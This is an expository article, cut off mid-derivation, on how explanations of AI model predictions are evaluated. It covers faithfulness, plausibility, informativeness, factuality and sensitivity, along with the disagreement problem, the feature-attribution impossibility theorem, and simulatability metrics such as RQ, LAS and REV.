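# Evaluating Model Explanations for Informativeness, Factuality and Sensitivity to Input Changes

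## What is a model explanation, and what do faithfulness and plausibility leave unmeasured?

An explanation of an AI model is any output offered as the reason for one of the model's predictions, such as a list of numbers, a few highlighted words, a sentence or a page of reasoning. The field that produces these explanations, explainable AI, exists because large neural networks compute their predictions through billions of arithmetic operations, which a doctor or loan officer who has to act on a prediction cannot read.

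The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) lists faithfulness and plausibility as the usual perspectives for evaluating explanations. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects how the model actually reached its output, and plausibility is the degree to which people find the explanation convincing. A convincing explanation may still add nothing to what its reader already knew, contain a falsehood about the world, or change when someone rewords the question even though the model's answer stays the same. Informativeness, factuality and explanation sensitivity cover these three cases, respectively.

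### Kinds of explanation

The task model is the model whose output needs explaining. It takes an input *x* and returns an output *y*. *REV* (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2022), a paper that scores written explanations by the new information in them, uses an example from CommonsenseQA, a collection of multiple-choice questions about everyday life. The input is the question "Where can personal mushrooms be kept fresh?" and the output is "refrigerator".

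A feature attribution gives each part of the input a number for its contribution to the prediction, so the mushroom question gets roughly one number per word. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes several ways to calculate these numbers. One is to delete or mask a word and measure how much the output changes. Gradient methods compute how sensitive the output is to tiny changes in the word's numerical representation. LIME fits a simple, readable model to the task model's behaviour near the input. Shapley methods, from game theory, calculate what each word contributes when it is added to different combinations of the other words.

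Highlighted text is coarser than an attribution because it only marks some words as important. Developers often derive it from an attribution by keeping the few highest-scoring words, so the reader can't see whether the top word mattered slightly more than the next or ten times as much. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) also keeps only the few highest-scoring words for its comparisons.

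Attributions and highlights can only point to parts of the input, and for many questions the reason for the answer isn't in the input. *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021) gives the example of a model that compares two sentences, one about a race dog running on a track and one about the same dog running around his yard. The correct label is "contradiction" because people do not usually have a race track in their yard. A highlight can mark words in the two sentences, but it cannot state this fact. A free-text rationale, which is an explanation in ordinary sentences, can. Both kinds of explanation can be wrong about the model, but a free-text rationale can also make false claims about the world, such as about dogs or yards.

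The order in which a model writes its answer and explanation also matters, because text written after an answer cannot have caused it. Some systems predict first and explain afterwards. Others explain first, as in chain-of-thought reasoning, where a language model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. Those steps might have caused the answer, but Sun warns that a coherent chain of reasoning may still rationalise an answer that other factors determined.

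### Faithfulness and plausibility

Much later work follows the definitions in Jacovi and Goldberg's (2020) opinion piece, *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. They define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to humans, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. They regard faithfulness as a matter of degree, because any explanation simplifies the process behind a decision and will depart from it on some inputs. Researchers still disagree about what an explanation has to match to count as faithful.

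It is easy to build a system whose explanations are plausible but not faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe one in which a separate text generator, trained on explanations that people wrote, justifies the model's decisions. The training encourages text that resembles human explanations but does not require that text to reflect the computation behind the decision. They worry that a judge who reads such a justification beside a prediction of reoffending may take it for the model's actual grounds, in which case a plausible but unfaithful explanation could be the worst kind.

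People do something similar. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026) cites research in which experimenters secretly manipulated the outcome of people's choices, and the participants still gave convincing reasons for them.

An explanation can help its users without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with a hypothetical system that displays an attribution over the input text, marking random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the sensible-looking displays and distrust the odd ones, so they make better decisions even though every display misrepresents what the model relied on.

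An explanation can also be faithful without being plausible, though this case is less familiar. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) discusses two models, one that turns a network's internal state into text and one that reconstructs the state from that text. The models could end up using a code in which ordinary words stand for directions in the network's internal space. The text would then encode the state accurately, but no human could understand it.

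Neither faithfulness nor plausibility requires the model to be right. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) observe that a language model explaining its own answer can make a wrong prediction and still explain faithfully how it got there. They also cite studies in which people often found such explanations persuasive when the prediction was incorrect. So a high plausibility rating is weak evidence both about the model and about whether its answer is true.

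### Four explanations of one answer

For a real language model nobody can observe the full reason behind an answer, which makes it hard to show these distinctions cleanly. The mushroom example therefore needs a stipulation. Suppose that the task model answered "refrigerator" because the word "fresh" appeared in the question, and that nothing else in the question made any difference. Now compare four explanations of its answer:

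- **A:** "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator."
- **B:** "Cold slows the microbes that spoil mushrooms."
- **C:** "A refrigerator removes all oxygen from the air around the mushrooms."
- **D:** "The word 'fresh' in the question triggered the answer."

Explanation A comes from Chen and colleagues, who use it as an example of a vacuous rationale, one that only combines the question and the answer into a statement. The other three were invented for comparison.

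B is true. *Recent advances and role of melatonin in post-harvest quality preservation of shiitake*, a review of mushroom storage, reports that low temperature reduces microbial growth, limits moisture loss and slows the mushrooms' respiration. According to *Microbial contamination and microbiome composition of fresh edible mushrooms* (2026), mushrooms typically stay marketable for one to three days at ambient temperature, and refrigeration can extend this to five to seven days.

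C is false, but a reader who half remembers that vacuum packing preserves food might well accept it. Oxygen does help some of the bacteria that spoil mushrooms. But its level around stored mushrooms depends on things like the packaging film, and a household refrigerator is full of ordinary air. Mushrooms keep respiring in the refrigerator. *Advances in the Role and Mechanisms of Essential Oils and Plant Extracts* gives a rate of 20–35 millilitres of carbon dioxide per kilogram per hour at 5 °C, compared with 132–158 at 20 °C.

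| Explanation | Likely to convince a lay reader? | Faithful to the model? | New information about mushrooms? | True? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: restates the answer | Perhaps | Names no cause | No | Yes |
| B: cold slows microbes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| C: no oxygen | Perhaps | No | In form only | No |
| D: the word "fresh" | Hardly | Yes | No | Yes, about the model |

Rating these four explanations for plausibility and faithfulness doesn't show which are correct or useful. B and C are both unfaithful, so if C convinces its reader, they get the same ratings, even though B is sound food science and C is an error. D is the only faithful explanation of the four, but it is the least useful to someone storing mushrooms.

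### Informativeness

Informativeness is how much information an explanation adds to what its recipient already has. The definition is incomplete until it specifies what the information is about and who receives it. Wiegreffe and Marasović adopt an old formula that treats explaining as a three-place relation, in which someone always explains something to someone. A child may learn a good deal from B, while a food scientist learns nothing.

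It matters even more whether the information is about the answer or about the model. B is informative about the answer, because it gives a reason why a refrigerator is the right place. But it is misleading about the model, because it suggests that the model drew on knowledge of microbes, which by assumption it did not. D gives no such reason, but it is informative about the model. Someone who has read D can predict that the model will probably also answer "refrigerator" when asked where to buy fresh mushrooms, a mistake that B would not help them foresee.

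Researchers use similar names for measures of two different things. Chen and colleagues' metric concerns information about the answer, while *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tests whether language models' explanations of their own answers help an observer predict what the same models do on related inputs. A method could therefore do well on one test and badly on the other.

### Factuality

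An explanation is factual if its statements are true of the world or of a source that the model received, such as a document it had to summarise. Factuality separates B from C, but informativeness does not, because C has everything one expects of an informative reason, including a mechanism that the question never mentioned. Chen and colleagues acknowledge, as a limitation of their metric, that it does not consider whether a rationale is factual.

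Faithfulness does not guarantee factuality either. If the model had instead learned from its training data the false belief that refrigerators remove oxygen, and had chosen its answer on that basis, C would be faithful but still false. A faithful explanation of such a model should contain the falsehood, because anyone auditing the model would want to find it. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) argues more generally that two scientific models can match a phenomenon perfectly while their internal structures differ, so a perfectly faithful description of one of them does not by itself establish how the phenomenon works.

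People's ratings also show that explanations can score much higher on one of these properties than on another. In *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations*, Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues (2021) gave the language model GPT-3 questions with their correct answers and had it write explanations. Crowdworkers then rated these and human-written explanations on seven attributes. GPT-3's explanations averaged close to the maximum of 1 for factuality but only 0.1 for new information. On the commonsense questions, the better of the two human-written collections averaged 0.6 for new information.

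The raters also judged whether each explanation was acceptable overall, which is roughly the closest the study comes to measuring plausibility. Across all the explanations, acceptability had a rank correlation of 0.31 with grammar, 0.17 with factuality and 0.05 with new information, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. These figures call for some caution, because the raters agreed with one another only moderately and the weak link with factuality may partly reflect how few of the explanations were false. Still, a developer who chose explanations by overall acceptability would hardly have favored those that gave new information.

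### Explanation sensitivity

Evaluators can judge informativeness and factuality from a single explanation of a single answer, but to measure explanation sensitivity they must compare explanations. Sensitivity is how much an explanation changes when someone perturbs the input (deliberately changes it) by adding noise, paraphrasing it or altering a fact. Low sensitivity to small or meaning-preserving perturbations is called stability. Sensitivity and stability describe the procedure that produces explanations rather than any one explanation.

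Suppose "mushrooms" is replaced with "strawberries" in the example. The word "fresh" is still there, so the model answers "refrigerator" for the same reason. A procedure that produces explanations like D returns the same sentence, as it should. One that produces explanations like B now returns text about mould on strawberries, even though the cause of the answer is the same. Now suppose the question drops "fresh" and asks only where personal mushrooms can be kept. Without the trigger, the model may answer something else, and a procedure that still returns D is stable but wrong. Whether an explanation should change therefore depends on how the perturbation affected the cause of the model's answer.

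Much of the literature treats stability as part of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg identify an assumption behind this practice, that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Under this assumption, an explanation method that gives different explanations for similar inputs and outputs is unfaithful. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey, likewise counts the consistency of attribution scores under input perturbations among the tests of faithfulness. At best, though, a stability test can show that an explanation method is unfaithful, not that it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg consider the assumption more useful for disproving faithfulness than for proving it. For example, a program that printed "cold slows microbes" after every question about food would never fail a stability test, even though its output doesn't depend on the model's reasoning.

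Even the disproof is less secure for current language models. Herrewijnen and colleagues object that removing a comma can change such a model's output, so two inputs that look alike to a person may differ for the model, and an explanation that changes between them might reflect a real difference. The case against the explanation is stronger when the experimenter can hold the model's functional state fixed. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) attempts this with models' reports about their own states, such as "I'm uncertain", and finds that rewording the description of the situation changes the reports while the models' functional state stays the same.

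## Why is there no single formal theory of explanation quality?

A formal theory of explanation quality would let two evaluators score the same explanations, reach the same ranking and state exactly why. Researchers have proposed hundreds of measures but no such theory. Part of the problem is loose vocabulary, which better definitions could fix. But even with better definitions, nobody could look up a large model's true reasons, and people would still want explanations for different purposes.

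### Many measures, few definitions

Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, reviewed the measures that a computer can calculate without asking human judges. (VXAI is their abbreviation for the evaluation of explainable AI.) They found 362 publications that had proposed such a measure or a variant of one, and sorted the resulting 400-odd measures into 41 groups. They then matched each group to one or more of seven desiderata, properties that an explanation ought to have:

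- **Parsimony:** the explanation is short and simple.
- **Plausibility:** it fits human expectations.
- **Coverage:** the method provides an explanation for every case.
- **Fidelity:** the explanation is faithful to the model.
- **Continuity:** similar cases get similar explanations.
- **Consistency:** repeated runs on the same case give the same explanation.
- **Efficiency:** the method is quick to run and works with many models.

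In Dembinsky and colleagues' classification, explanation sensitivity falls under continuity, which has six groups of measures. Informativeness and factuality are not listed. The closest measures to informativeness are two groups that use mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. One group, under fidelity, uses mutual information with the model's output, and the other, under parsimony, uses mutual information with the input. Each group is based on a single publication, and neither accounts for what the recipient already knew.

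Factuality is covered even less. Plausibility is the closest property, but a false explanation can fit people's expectations well, as with the claim that a refrigerator keeps mushrooms fresh by removing oxygen. One likely reason is that the field has mostly evaluated numerical explanations. Only two of the 41 groups had published uses on written explanations, where factuality matters most.

An earlier scheme, the Co-12 properties that Nauta and colleagues published in 2023, has the same gap. As Dembinsky and colleagues describe it, six of the properties concern content (correctness, completeness, consistency, continuity, contrastivity and covariate complexity), three concern presentation (compactness, composition and confidence) and three concern the user (context, coherence and controllability). Correctness here means being right about the model, another name for faithfulness. Coherence,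 or agreement with the user's prior knowledge, resembles factuality but can work against informativeness, because an explanation that repeats what the user already believes is perfectly coherent.

Two of the Co-12 properties overlap with informativeness. Completeness is how much of the model's reasoning the explanation captures, and context is how relevant the explanation is to a particular user. Dembinsky and colleagues reviewed only automatic measures, which need no user. They left out context, the property that depends most on the user, because it is too subjective to measure automatically.

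A second review, *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026), used a language model to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about the claims in 617 explainability papers from three large machine-learning conferences. By the model's count, 77% of the papers proposed a new method, and 56% claimed to test faithfulness. Only 11% formally defined what explainability was supposed to achieve, and 11% reported a user study.

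Moshkovitz and colleagues checked 25 of the language model's answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them. The 11% figures are rough, because an error rate of about 12% is as large as the figures themselves. But errors of that size could hardly account for the gap between 77% and 11%.

Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Feature attribution was the most popular choice, but its 24 users had used 16 different techniques. About half of the respondents had picked their method because it was easy to implement or well documented, while 29% cited rigorous research behind it. When asked about difficulties, 44% said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality. Even so, roughly three-quarters found the explanations moderately or significantly helpful. Most respondents were academics, and Moshkovitz and colleagues concede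 that satisfied users may have been more willing to take part.

### One word for several quantities

Inconsistent terminology is one obstacle, as the word "completeness" shows. In the Co-12 scheme, it is the share of the model's reasoning that an explanation captures. Moshkovitz and colleagues use it for whether an explanation covers enough for its intended use. In feature attribution, it means that the numbers given to all the features add up to the difference between the model's output and a reference output. An attribution can meet this last condition exactly and still be far too coarse for its reader.

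"Sensitivity" is even more ambiguous because, besides explanation sensitivity, it can mean a rule that any feature that changes the prediction must receive a non-zero number, or, in statistics, the proportion of true cases that a test detects. A method should usually have low explanation sensitivity and the highest possible statistical sensitivity. "Novelty," which appears in some lists of desirable properties, refers to whether the input lies outside the model's training data, though it sounds like it means new information for the reader.

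Researchers also use different names, such as continuity, stability and robustness, for roughly the same property, and even a measure with a fixed name, such as Max-Sensitivity, has competing formulas. A common glossary would clear up much of this confusion, but researchers would still have to decide which of the quantities they want.

### No answer key

Ideally, researchers would test a measure of faithfulness against explanations already known to be correct. No such set exists for a large network, so they use substitutes, each with its own flaw.

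The most common substitute is a data set with known answers, which Dembinsky and colleagues found in 119 of their sources. In some of these data sets, people have marked the parts of the input that justify the correct label, which shows what a person would rely on. If annotators marked "mushrooms" as the crucial word in the question about where to keep them, an explanation that pointed to "fresh" would score badly, even if the model had reacted only to "fresh". Researchers can avoid this by building artificial data or simple models whose workings they know, but then they have to assume that the results carry over to models whose workings are unknown.

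Another approach is to remove the features that an explanation marks as important and see whether the output changes. It may not change if other features carry the same information, even when the model used the removed ones. Some researchers retrain the model without those features, but this produces a different model, whose behaviour is uncertain evidence about the original. Moshkovitz and colleagues point out that these tests capture different ideas of faithfulness, so a method can pass one and fail another.

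### The disagreement problem

Without a known correct explanation to check against, practitioners often compare explanations with one another. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies. Of these, 22 almost always ran several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree.

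The interviewees had definite ideas about what counts as disagreement. They looked at which features came out on top, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the prediction. All but one thought the raw numbers from different methods were not comparable. Krishna and colleagues turned these ideas into six measures, the simplest of which is

feature agreement = (number of features that appear in both top-*k* lists) / *k*

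Suppose two methods explain why a model rated a defendant as likely to reoffend. The first method's top three features are prior convictions, age and time in jail, in that order, and the second's are age, prior convictions and sex. Two of the three features match, so feature agreement is 2/3. Rank agreement also requires a feature to hold the same position in both lists, so it is 0. If the methods differ only on whether age counted for or against the defendant, sign agreement is 1/3. Signed rank agreement requires both position and sign to match. The remaining two measures compare how the methods order any set of features the user chooses. One uses a standard rank correlation, and the other uses the share of feature pairs that both methods put in the same order.

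Krishna and colleagues then compared six popular methods on four data sets, including COMPAS, which describes 4,937 defendants by seven features. For a neural network trained on COMPAS, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods produced negative rank correlations on multiple defendants, so features near the top of one ranking tended to be near the bottom of the other. For a network that classified news articles, rank agreement among the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs.

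Some scores need their own baseline. On COMPAS, Krishna and colleagues compared the top five features out of seven. Any two such lists must share at least three features, so feature agreement could not fall below 0.6, and two lists drawn at random would average about 0.71. A fairly high feature agreement on these data is therefore weak evidence that two explanations agree more than chance would produce.

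For images, the rank correlation between explanation methods depended on whether the features were large patches or single pixels. LIME and KernelSHAP, which both perturb the input, had a correlation of 0.90 on patches. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which both use the model's gradients, had a correlation of 0.001 on pixels.

Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of conflicting explanations to about two dozen people and asked which explanation in each pair they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as always choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

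*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem: Explanation Consensus as a Training Objective* (2023) proposes letting developers control how much explanation methods disagree when they train the task model. This might make the model easier to explain. But two methods can also agree because they make the same mistake, so agreement alone does not show that either is right.

### Hidden choices

Methods can disagree even when everyone knows exactly how the model works. Take a made-up credit model that computes

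score = 2 × income + savings

for an applicant with an income of 5 and savings of 6. The score is 16. How much did each feature contribute?

Compared with someone with no income or savings, income contributed 10 points and savings 6. Compared with an average applicant, with an income of 5 and savings of 2, income contributed nothing and savings contributed 4. The gradient, which is the change in the score per unit of each feature, is 2 for income and 1 for savings. All three results are correct, but they measure different things. A similar difference may explain why Krishna and colleagues found that the plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, an averaged gradient, but disagreed with methods that multiply gradients by feature values.

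The reference point in this example, the person with nothing or the average applicant, is called the baseline. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list it as one of five choices that an attribution method may involve:

- what it means for a feature to be absent
- the baseline
- the path along which the method moves from the baseline to the actual input
- which altered inputs count as nearby
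- what quantity the method passes backwards through the network's layers

Software often makes these choices for the user, though they can matter a good deal. One way to define a feature's absence is to replace it with values from the reference data, ignoring its links to the other features. Another is to average over cases that match on the features still present. The two definitions agree only if the features are statistically independent, which income and savings would not be in real data.

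Sarpong and Commey conclude that asking which of two conflicting attributions is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms, or formal requirements, one prefers. This fits the credit example, where the disagreement disappears once each number is stated with the question it answers. However, their conclusion does not help a user choose a question, and it leaves open whether an attribution that meets attractive axioms helps answer the user's question.

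### What the impossibility theorem proves

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, studied that last problem. They consider a user who sees only the attribution for one input and wants to know how the model would respond if a single feature moved by a limited amount. A loan applicant, for example, may want to know whether a somewhat higher income would raise or lower the chance of approval. Their theorem holds under these conditions:

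- **The method is complete.** The attributions add up to the model's output minus its average output over the baseline.
- **The method is linear.** If the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature receives the number it would get from its own function alone.
- **The baseline extends beyond the question.** It gives some probability to values of the feature outside the range that the user is asking about.
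- **The class of possible models is rich enough.** It includes models that behave in the way under test inside that range and follow a simple two-piece linear function outside it. Moderately sized neural networks of a standard type meet this condition.
- **The user's rule has to work in the worst case.** It must give good answers for every model in the class, including the least favourable one.

SHAP, the best-known Shapley method, and Integrated Gradients are both complete and linear. The theorem compares two probabilities. Specificity is the lowest probability, over all the models in which more income helps, that the user correctly concludes that it helps. Sensitivity, in the statistical sense, is the lowest probability, over all the models in which more income hurts, that the user correctly concludes that it hurts. Under the conditions above,

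specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Someone who ignores the attribution and flips a coin gets 0.5 on both, which already reaches this limit, so in the worst case using the attribution is no better than guessing.

Two models that use only income show why. Suppose an applicant's income is 5 and the baseline is 0. Under model A, the score stays at 0 until income reaches 4, then rises by 1 per unit, so it is 1 at an income of 5. Under model B, the score climbs steadily from 0 to 2 at an income of 4, then falls by 1 per unit, so it is also 1 at an income of 5. Any complete method must give income an attribution of 1 − 0 = 1 in both cases, even though a small raise would help the applicant under A and hurt them under B.

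The general proof works the same way. Whatever the model does near the input, one can give the attribution any value by changing the model's behaviour further away. Linearity extends the argument to many features, because the example can be a model that depends on only one of them.

The theorem shows that satisfying its two requirements does not guarantee an answer to the user's question. SHAP and Integrated Gradients satisfy both. Some summaries misstate the theorem. Sarpong and Commey, for instance, write that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, and that disagreement between methods is therefore unavoidable.

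The theorem does not cover every method. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that, for small enough changes, a test using the plain gradient can always distinguish a feature with an appreciable effect from one with almost none. Attributions can also work for linear models, which are not a rich enough class for the theorem to apply.

A worst-case result might have little to do with ordinary networks, so Bilodeau and colleagues also analysed a family of one-feature models too simple for the theorem to apply. They showed that a complete and linear attribution would have the wrong sign for between a quarter and half of these models. They also trained neural networks on eight standard data sets and used attributions to judge which way to move a feature and whether the model depended on it. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better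 on simple tabular data, but every method was close to chance on images.

They suggest instead deciding what one wants to know and then querying the model repeatedly with changed inputs. For the loan applicant, this means entering a slightly higher income and looking at the score. This takes more computation but answers the question directly.

The theorem matters for a general theory because it shows that completeness does not guard against a wrong answer to the applicant's question, even though an explanation that accounts for the whole output seems better in itself than one that leaves part of it unexplained. A formal property is useful only if it helps with a particular task, and a property that helps with one task may be irrelevant to another.

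### Different users and different kinds of explanation

Moshkovitz and colleagues give two examples of explanations that are correct in some respect but useless to their recipients. One tells a person that the model's decision would have been different had they been younger. The other is a heat map that correctly highlights a lesion the radiologist has already found in a mammogram. The heat map might reassure a developer that the model uses the right part of the image, but it gives the radiologist no new information. An informativeness score that ignored the recipient would have to rate the heat map the same for both.

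Their survey suggests that this variety of purposes is normal. Understanding patterns in data, increasing trust, and debugging models were each goals for more than half of the respondents. These aims can conflict. For example, an explanation that exposes a model's reliance on a watermark helps someone debug the model but fails someone who wants to increase trust in it, though ideally that person would want only warranted trust.

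A single theory is also hard to formulate because explanations take different forms. An evaluator can add up the numbers in an attribution, rank them and compare their signs, but cannot do this with the sentence "Cold slows the microbes that spoil mushrooms", which has to be checked against food science. An attribution of 0.3 for the word "fresh" contains no claim about the world to check, and it describes the model only relative to a method and a baseline.

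Evaluators can translate between the two forms, but they lose information. They could reduce the sentence to the input words it mentions and compare those with an attribution, but they would lose its claim about microbes. They could also turn the attribution into a sentence, such as "the model relied mainly on the word 'fresh'", and check whether it is true. Dembinsky and colleagues recommend judging the underlying attribution in such cases, because putting it into words adds no new content.

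### Attempts at unification

Several researchers have tried to organize these criteria. In *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations*, Pinto and Paquette (2024), who work on educational software, arrange them in a hierarchy. They argue that a useful explanation must be intelligible, which requires plausibility, and faithful, which requires stability. They describe the hierarchy in words, without formulas.

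The link between plausibility and intelligibility in Pinto and Paquette's hierarchy looks wrong. "The word 'fresh' triggered the answer" is an implausible reason for keeping mushrooms in a refrigerator, but it is easy to understand. Pinto and Paquette themselves treat a faithful but implausible explanation as evidence of a problem with the model. Such an explanation is very useful to a developer, yet under their hierarchy an implausible explanation cannot be useful.

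The link between stability and faithfulness is more defensible, and they claim only that an explanation that is not adequately stable is unlikely to be faithful. This claim still depends on the model itself being stable, which is why Herrewijnen and colleagues object to stability tests.

The hierarchy also doesn't cover whether an explanation gives new information or is true of the world. Suppose a program flags a student as disengaged, and the explanation shown to his teacher is that he skipped most of the exercises. The explanation may be intelligible, plausible, faithful and stable, but a teacher who watched him skip them learns nothing new about the student.

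The more mathematical proposals are narrower in scope. Sarpong and Commey put the main families of attribution methods into one notation and offer a ten-item checklist of assumptions for authors to report. This makes disagreements much easier to trace, but only for numerical attributions. Bilodeau and colleagues in effect define an attribution as informative if it lets a user answer a stated question about the model better than by guessing. This definition is strict and testable, but it assumes that the user has no other information, and it does not cover truth about the world.

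| Framework | What it sets out | Informativeness | Factuality | Explanation sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dembinsky and colleagues | Which properties existing measures address | Mutual information only, with no recipient | Absent | Covered, as continuity |
| Pinto and Paquette | Which criteria depend on which, in words | Absent | Absent | Covered, as a condition for faithfulness |
| Sarpong and Commey | Assumptions behind numerical attributions | Not among the five choices | Not among the five choices | Discussed as a source of failures |
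| Bilodeau and colleagues | Whether an attribution answers a question about the model | Covered, about the model only | Absent | Absent; the theorem concerns changes in the model's output |

Dembinsky and colleagues found several proposals for combining the separate measures into a single score, including weighted sums, but no consensus on how to do it. Choosing weights requires judging what matters, such as how much brevity makes up for a loss of fidelity, and a developer and a loan applicant have little reason to choose the same weights.

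### Does the field need a single theory?

Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that inventing more explanation methods without a theory of quality will probably add to the confusion. They discuss the objection that it's too early to expect such a theory, since practice has often come before theory in machine learning, and deep learning became useful long before anyone could say why it worked. Researchers could likewise keep inventing explanation methods and learn from the good ones what makes an explanation good. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that anyone could see whether a deep network's predictions had improved, while explanation research has no comparably clear signal of progress.

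The reply is convincing for explanation quality in general, but less so for specific tasks. Bilodeau and colleagues' experiments show that once researchers choose a question about a model, such as which way to move a feature, they can count how often each method answers it correctly. Deep learning had this kind of signal, and explanation methods could use it to improve before anyone has a general theory. Moshkovitz and colleagues similarly propose that researchers treat properties such as stability and brevity as hypotheses, and check for each task whether explanations that have more of them help people do better.

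A different objection is that there should be several theories, because there are several things to explain and several kinds of people to explain them to. Sarpong and Commey's view of conflicting attributions suggests this, and the credit example supports it, since no amount of further research would show that the average applicant is the only correct baseline. But anyone could then defend a poor explanation by choosing a standard that it happens to meet. This would be harder if authors met Moshkovitz and colleagues' requirements to define what an explanation is for and make claims that an experiment could refute. A bank that uses attributions to tell rejected applicants how to improve their chances would then have to show that applicants who follow the advice get higher scores, and it could not defend a bad result by pointing out that its attributions sum correctly.

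## How much new information does an explanation add?

One way to measure how much information an explanation adds is to have a second model, the evaluator, predict the answer with and without the explanation. If the explanation contains useful information, the evaluator should do better with it. Researchers also call the evaluator a simulator when it predicts the task model's answer, whether or not that answer is correct. The main measures differ in which answer the evaluator predicts, how they score its predictions, and what information it receives besides the explanation.

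### Counting correct predictions

The simplest measure is Rationale Quality (RQ), which Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, used to compare sources of rationales. They trained one copy of T5, a language model from 2019, to answer from the input alone, and another to answer from the input and a rationale. Then

RQ = accuracy with input and rationale − accuracy with input alone

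Accuracy here means agreement with the data set's correct answer. Predicting the task model's own answer would fit the purpose of an explanation better, but Wiegreffe and colleagues also gave their models very noisy inputs, which made the answers too garbled to predict. To check the automatic measure, one of them scored 60 examples from both main data sets by hand and agreed with it 82.5% of the time.

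One of these data sets was CoS-E, a collection of human-written rationales for CommonsenseQA questions. The human rationales raised the evaluator's accuracy by 19 to 21 percentage points, depending on the version of the data. Rationales from a T5 model that answered and explained together lowered it by about 6 points. The model may still have explained its answers well, because a good argument for a wrong answer could only lead the evaluator away from the correct one. RQ therefore depends on both the quality of the explanations and the accuracy of the task model.

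Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, have the simulator predict the task model's own output, ŷ. Their measure, LAS, also tries to control for label leakage, which occurs when an explanation gives the answer away. It takes four steps:

1. The simulator predicts ŷ from the explanation alone. If it succeeds, the explanation goes into the leaking group, and otherwise into the nonleaking group.
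2. The simulator predicts ŷ from the input alone, and again from the input and the explanation. An explanation scores 1 if it turns a wrong prediction into a right one, −1 if it does the reverse, and 0 if it changes neither.
3. The average score in the leaking group is LAS₁, and the average in the nonleaking group is LAS₀.
4. The final score is the plain average of the two groups, whatever their sizes:

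LAS = ½ (LAS₀ + LAS₁)

Suppose 90 out of 100 explanations leak. Those 90 raise the number of correct predictions from 60 to 90, so LAS₁ is 0.33. The other 10 lower it from 6 to 5, so LAS₀ is −0.10. An ordinary average over all 100 explanations would be 0.29, but LAS is only about 0.12 because it gives the two groups equal weight.

Such lopsided groups are common. Hase and colleagues estimate that human explanations leak about 85% of the time in CoS-E and about 97% of the time in e-SNLI, a collection of explanations about whether one sentence follows from another. At 97%, the 3% of explanations that don't leak determine half of the score. *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (2022) repeats the related criticism that very frequent leakage can undo the effect of averaging across the groups.

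The adjustment can reverse how a model's explanations rank against human ones. On CommonsenseQA, one T5 model explained each answer after choosing it. The simulator predicted 92% of the model's answers when given its explanations, and 90% of the human answers when given human explanations. But the model's explanations had an LAS of −1.3 percentage points, compared with 14.7 for the human explanations.

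Three of the researchers also took the simulator's role on 600 examples. Their scores had a rank correlation of only 0.29 with those of the T5 simulator. Of the 159 explanations scored as helpful to T5, 50 were helpful to the researchers. Most of the rest made no difference, often because the researchers could already predict the answer from the input.

### Why a restatement can score well

Neither RQ nor LAS can distinguish a reason from a restated answer. In the mushroom example, suppose the evaluator guesses "cupboard" from the question alone. The vacuous rationale "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator" corrects the guess, so it scores a full point. "Cold slows the microbes that spoil mushrooms" may also correct the guess, but it can't score more than one point. If the evaluator guesses "refrigerator" from the question alone, both rationales score zero.

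LAS would put the restatement in the leaking group, where it would still score a point. The grouping keeps leaking explanations from dominating the average but does not penalise them for leaking. Hase and colleagues intended this because they do not think leakage makes an explanation bad.

When Chen and colleagues tested vacuous rationales for ECQA, a more carefully written collection of explanations for CommonsenseQA, both LAS and RQ gave them quite high scores. Human ratings also do little to screen out such rationales, because in Hase and colleagues' study, the best predictor of crowdworkers' ratings was whether the simulator could guess the answer from the explanation alone.

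### From mutual information to V-information

Chen and colleagues' own metric, REV (Rationale Evaluation with conditional V-information), makes two changes. It uses the evaluator's probabilities, so it can detect a gain in confidence even when the predicted answer stays the same. It also gives the evaluator a vacuous rationale from the start, so a rationale that only restates the answer should add nothing to the score.

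The derivation begins with entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The entropy of the answer, H(Y), is the average of −log p(y), where p(y) is the probability of answer y. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Two equally likely answers have an entropy of log 2, or 0.69 nats, and a certain answer has an entropy of 0. The mutual information between the answer Y and the rationale R is the amount by which knowing the rationale reduces this uncertainty:

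I(Y; R) = H(Y) − H(Y | R)

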